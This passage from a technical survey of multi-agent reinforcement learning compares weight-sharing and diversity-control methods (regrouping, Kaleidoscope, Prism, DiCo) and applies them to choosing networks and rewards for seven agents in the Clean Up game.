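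The method matched or beat seven alternatives on every task, using the same settings throughout. On a 15-agent task, the average reward stayed between −9.5 and −11.2 whether it regrouped the agents every 20 updates or every 2,000. In an easy StarCraft battle, the agents tended towards similar policies despite their different unit types. In a harder battle with the same types, the distances between policies closely matched the unit types. Agents with identical abilities also developed measurable differences through their interactions, which grouping based on random play would probably miss.

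Regrouping slowed training to 71% of the speed of full sharing, and separate networks ran at 95%. The benefit of sharing is therefore that each network gets more data, which a small team that can easily run more simulations may not need.

### Sharing part of every network

Other methods let every agent share some of its weights with all the others. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent's action values are the sum of a common part and an individual part:

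$$Q_i(a \mid \tau_i) = Q^S(a \mid \tau_i) + Q^I_i(a \mid \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the agent's history. A penalty on the size of $Q^I_i$ keeps the agents close to the common part. An extra reward pushes the other way, by paying agents for trajectories that reveal which agent produced them.

In a small game, four agents start in a central room and collect dots from four side rooms. The agents learned to rely mainly on the individual parts of their networks while moving towards different rooms, and mainly on the shared part once they were inside and searching for dots.

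*Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) keeps one set of weights and uses a mask to switch some of them off for each agent. Agent $i$ uses a weight only if the weight's absolute value exceeds a threshold learned for that agent. A diversity term in the objective rewards differences between the agents' masks. In the ablations, removing this term hurt performance most. Without it, the masks lowered performance because they left each policy with fewer weights.

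Prism masks singular values rather than individual weights. It writes each weight matrix as $W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^\top$, a singular value decomposition in which the list $s$ determines how strongly the matrix uses each of a set of directions. All agents share $U$ and $V$, and each has its own mask on part of $s$. For $A$ agents and a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, Kim and colleagues count $(A+1)d^2$ numbers for masks on individual weights and $2d^2 + d + Ad$ for Prism.

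With $d = 64$ and seven agents, masking individual weights requires storing 32,768 numbers, and Prism requires 8,704. Seven separate matrices need 28,672, so masking individual weights saves training data but not memory. In Kim and colleagues' measurements with 1,024 agents, masks made up 99.9% of the storage for Kaleidoscope and 14.8% for Prism. They tested Prism only with algorithms that reuse stored experience, and they leave its use with MAPPO to later work. *Kaleidoscope*'s experiments likewise used QMIX and MATD3, not PPO. HyperMARL, which generates each agent's weights from its ID, does have results with PPO.

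### Setting the amount of difference

Diversity Control (DiCo), the method of Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lets the designer fix the team's System Neural Diversity (SND) in advance. Patel and Jerath's search for the best level of difference uses the same kind of policy, which adds an individual deviation to a shared output:

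$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o).$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the shared part, $\pi_{h,i}$ is agent $i$'s deviation, $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the target and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. If the deviations have a diversity of 0.2 and the target is 0.6, DiCo multiplies the deviations by 3. The guarantee relies on continuous actions and a diversity measure that scales in proportion to the deviations.

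The clearest gain came in Tag, where two agents chase a third. Separate policies without a constraint reached an SND of 0.3, and both chasers ran straight at the target. When Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok forced an SND of 0.6, the reward almost doubled. The chasers learned to cut off escape routes, and sometimes one guarded half the field while the other made the tags. Agents that are free to differ can therefore still learn behaviours that are too similar.

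#### The objection that forced difference costs reward

Forcing agents to differ can also make them perform worse, and much of the evidence comes from the developers of these methods. When two agents had to reach the same goal, the reward fell as the DiCo target rose from 0 to 1. At 1, only one agent reached the goal, because the other had to act differently. When four agents pushed a package together, they learned fastest with targets of 0 and 0.1, and did worse with a target of 1.2 than with no constraint. Similarly, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues lost its advantage in football and on a hard StarCraft map when they removed the penalty that limits individual parts.

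Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok reply that a bonus for diversity changes what the agents maximise, whereas DiCo leaves the objective alone and restricts the policies. That is true, but a restriction can exclude the best policy, as it did in the task with a single goal. More usefully, they say that the diversity target can be low, or a range instead of a fixed value. To choose a target, they suggest measuring the SND of an unconstrained team and then training at several levels around that value. In Tag, the measurement alone would have suggested a target half as high as the one that worked.

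Comparisons should account for the search for a good DiCo target. Büchi and colleagues had to search for one on each of their six tasks, and reported only the best. On an unfamiliar task, it is safer to start with a method that allows agents to differ without requiring it, and to force them to differ only when a pilot shows that more diversity raises the return. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that diversity is key to team play, even among physically identical agents, which may hold for tasks like Tag but is a poor default assumption for a new task.

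### Seven agents in Clean Up

In Clean Up, the reward should be chosen before the network. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, agents with a common reward earned 970, while agents with individual rewards earned nothing. Every network arrangement being compared should therefore use a reward that includes what teammates earn, and a common reward is the simplest.

Differences in behaviour between agents raise the return in Clean Up, but probably not by much, since fixed roles mainly save walking time. If agents that both clean the river and collect apples spend 6% of their steps walking between the two, fixed roles contribute about 6% of the return, or 58 out of 970. The 6% is assumed, but the designer can measure the walking share in recorded play.

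The agents can mostly tell their situations apart, because one at the river sees dirty water and one in the orchard sees apples. But an agent in the orchard that can't see the river won't know whether the river needs cleaning. Memory or an agent ID could help.

Training seven separate networks is computationally feasible, and data is plentiful. SocialJax simulates Clean Up at about 430,000 steps per second with 1,024 copies of the game and random actions, so simulating 300 million steps takes about 12 minutes, not counting learning. Separate networks have matched a shared one in SocialJax with 256 copies of the game.

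These answers favour starting with one shared network without IDs, since it is the simplest option and nothing suggests that it gets lower returns. A version with IDs and one with separate networks take little enough compute to run as checks, but their returns alone are unlikely to show whether roles raise them. Returns in Guo and colleagues' runs with a common reward had a standard deviation of 90, so with ten runs per version the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 40. Detecting a gain of 58 with 80% probability would take nearly 40 runs per version.

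Counting what the agents do is more informative. If the seven agents go to the river together and leave it together, the agents sharing a network are not dividing the work, and the designer should add memory or IDs. If the same agents clean in every episode when the networks are separate, and those teams spend much less time walking, lasting roles are worth having.

If IDs then fail to produce such roles in a shared network, separate networks are the obvious next step for a team of seven. For a larger team, the remaining options are HyperMARL and regrouping during training, both of which have results with PPO-type learners and discrete actions. Grouping from random play would put all the agents together, since they have the same abilities and rewards. DiCo needs continuous actions, and the masking methods have not been tested with PPO.
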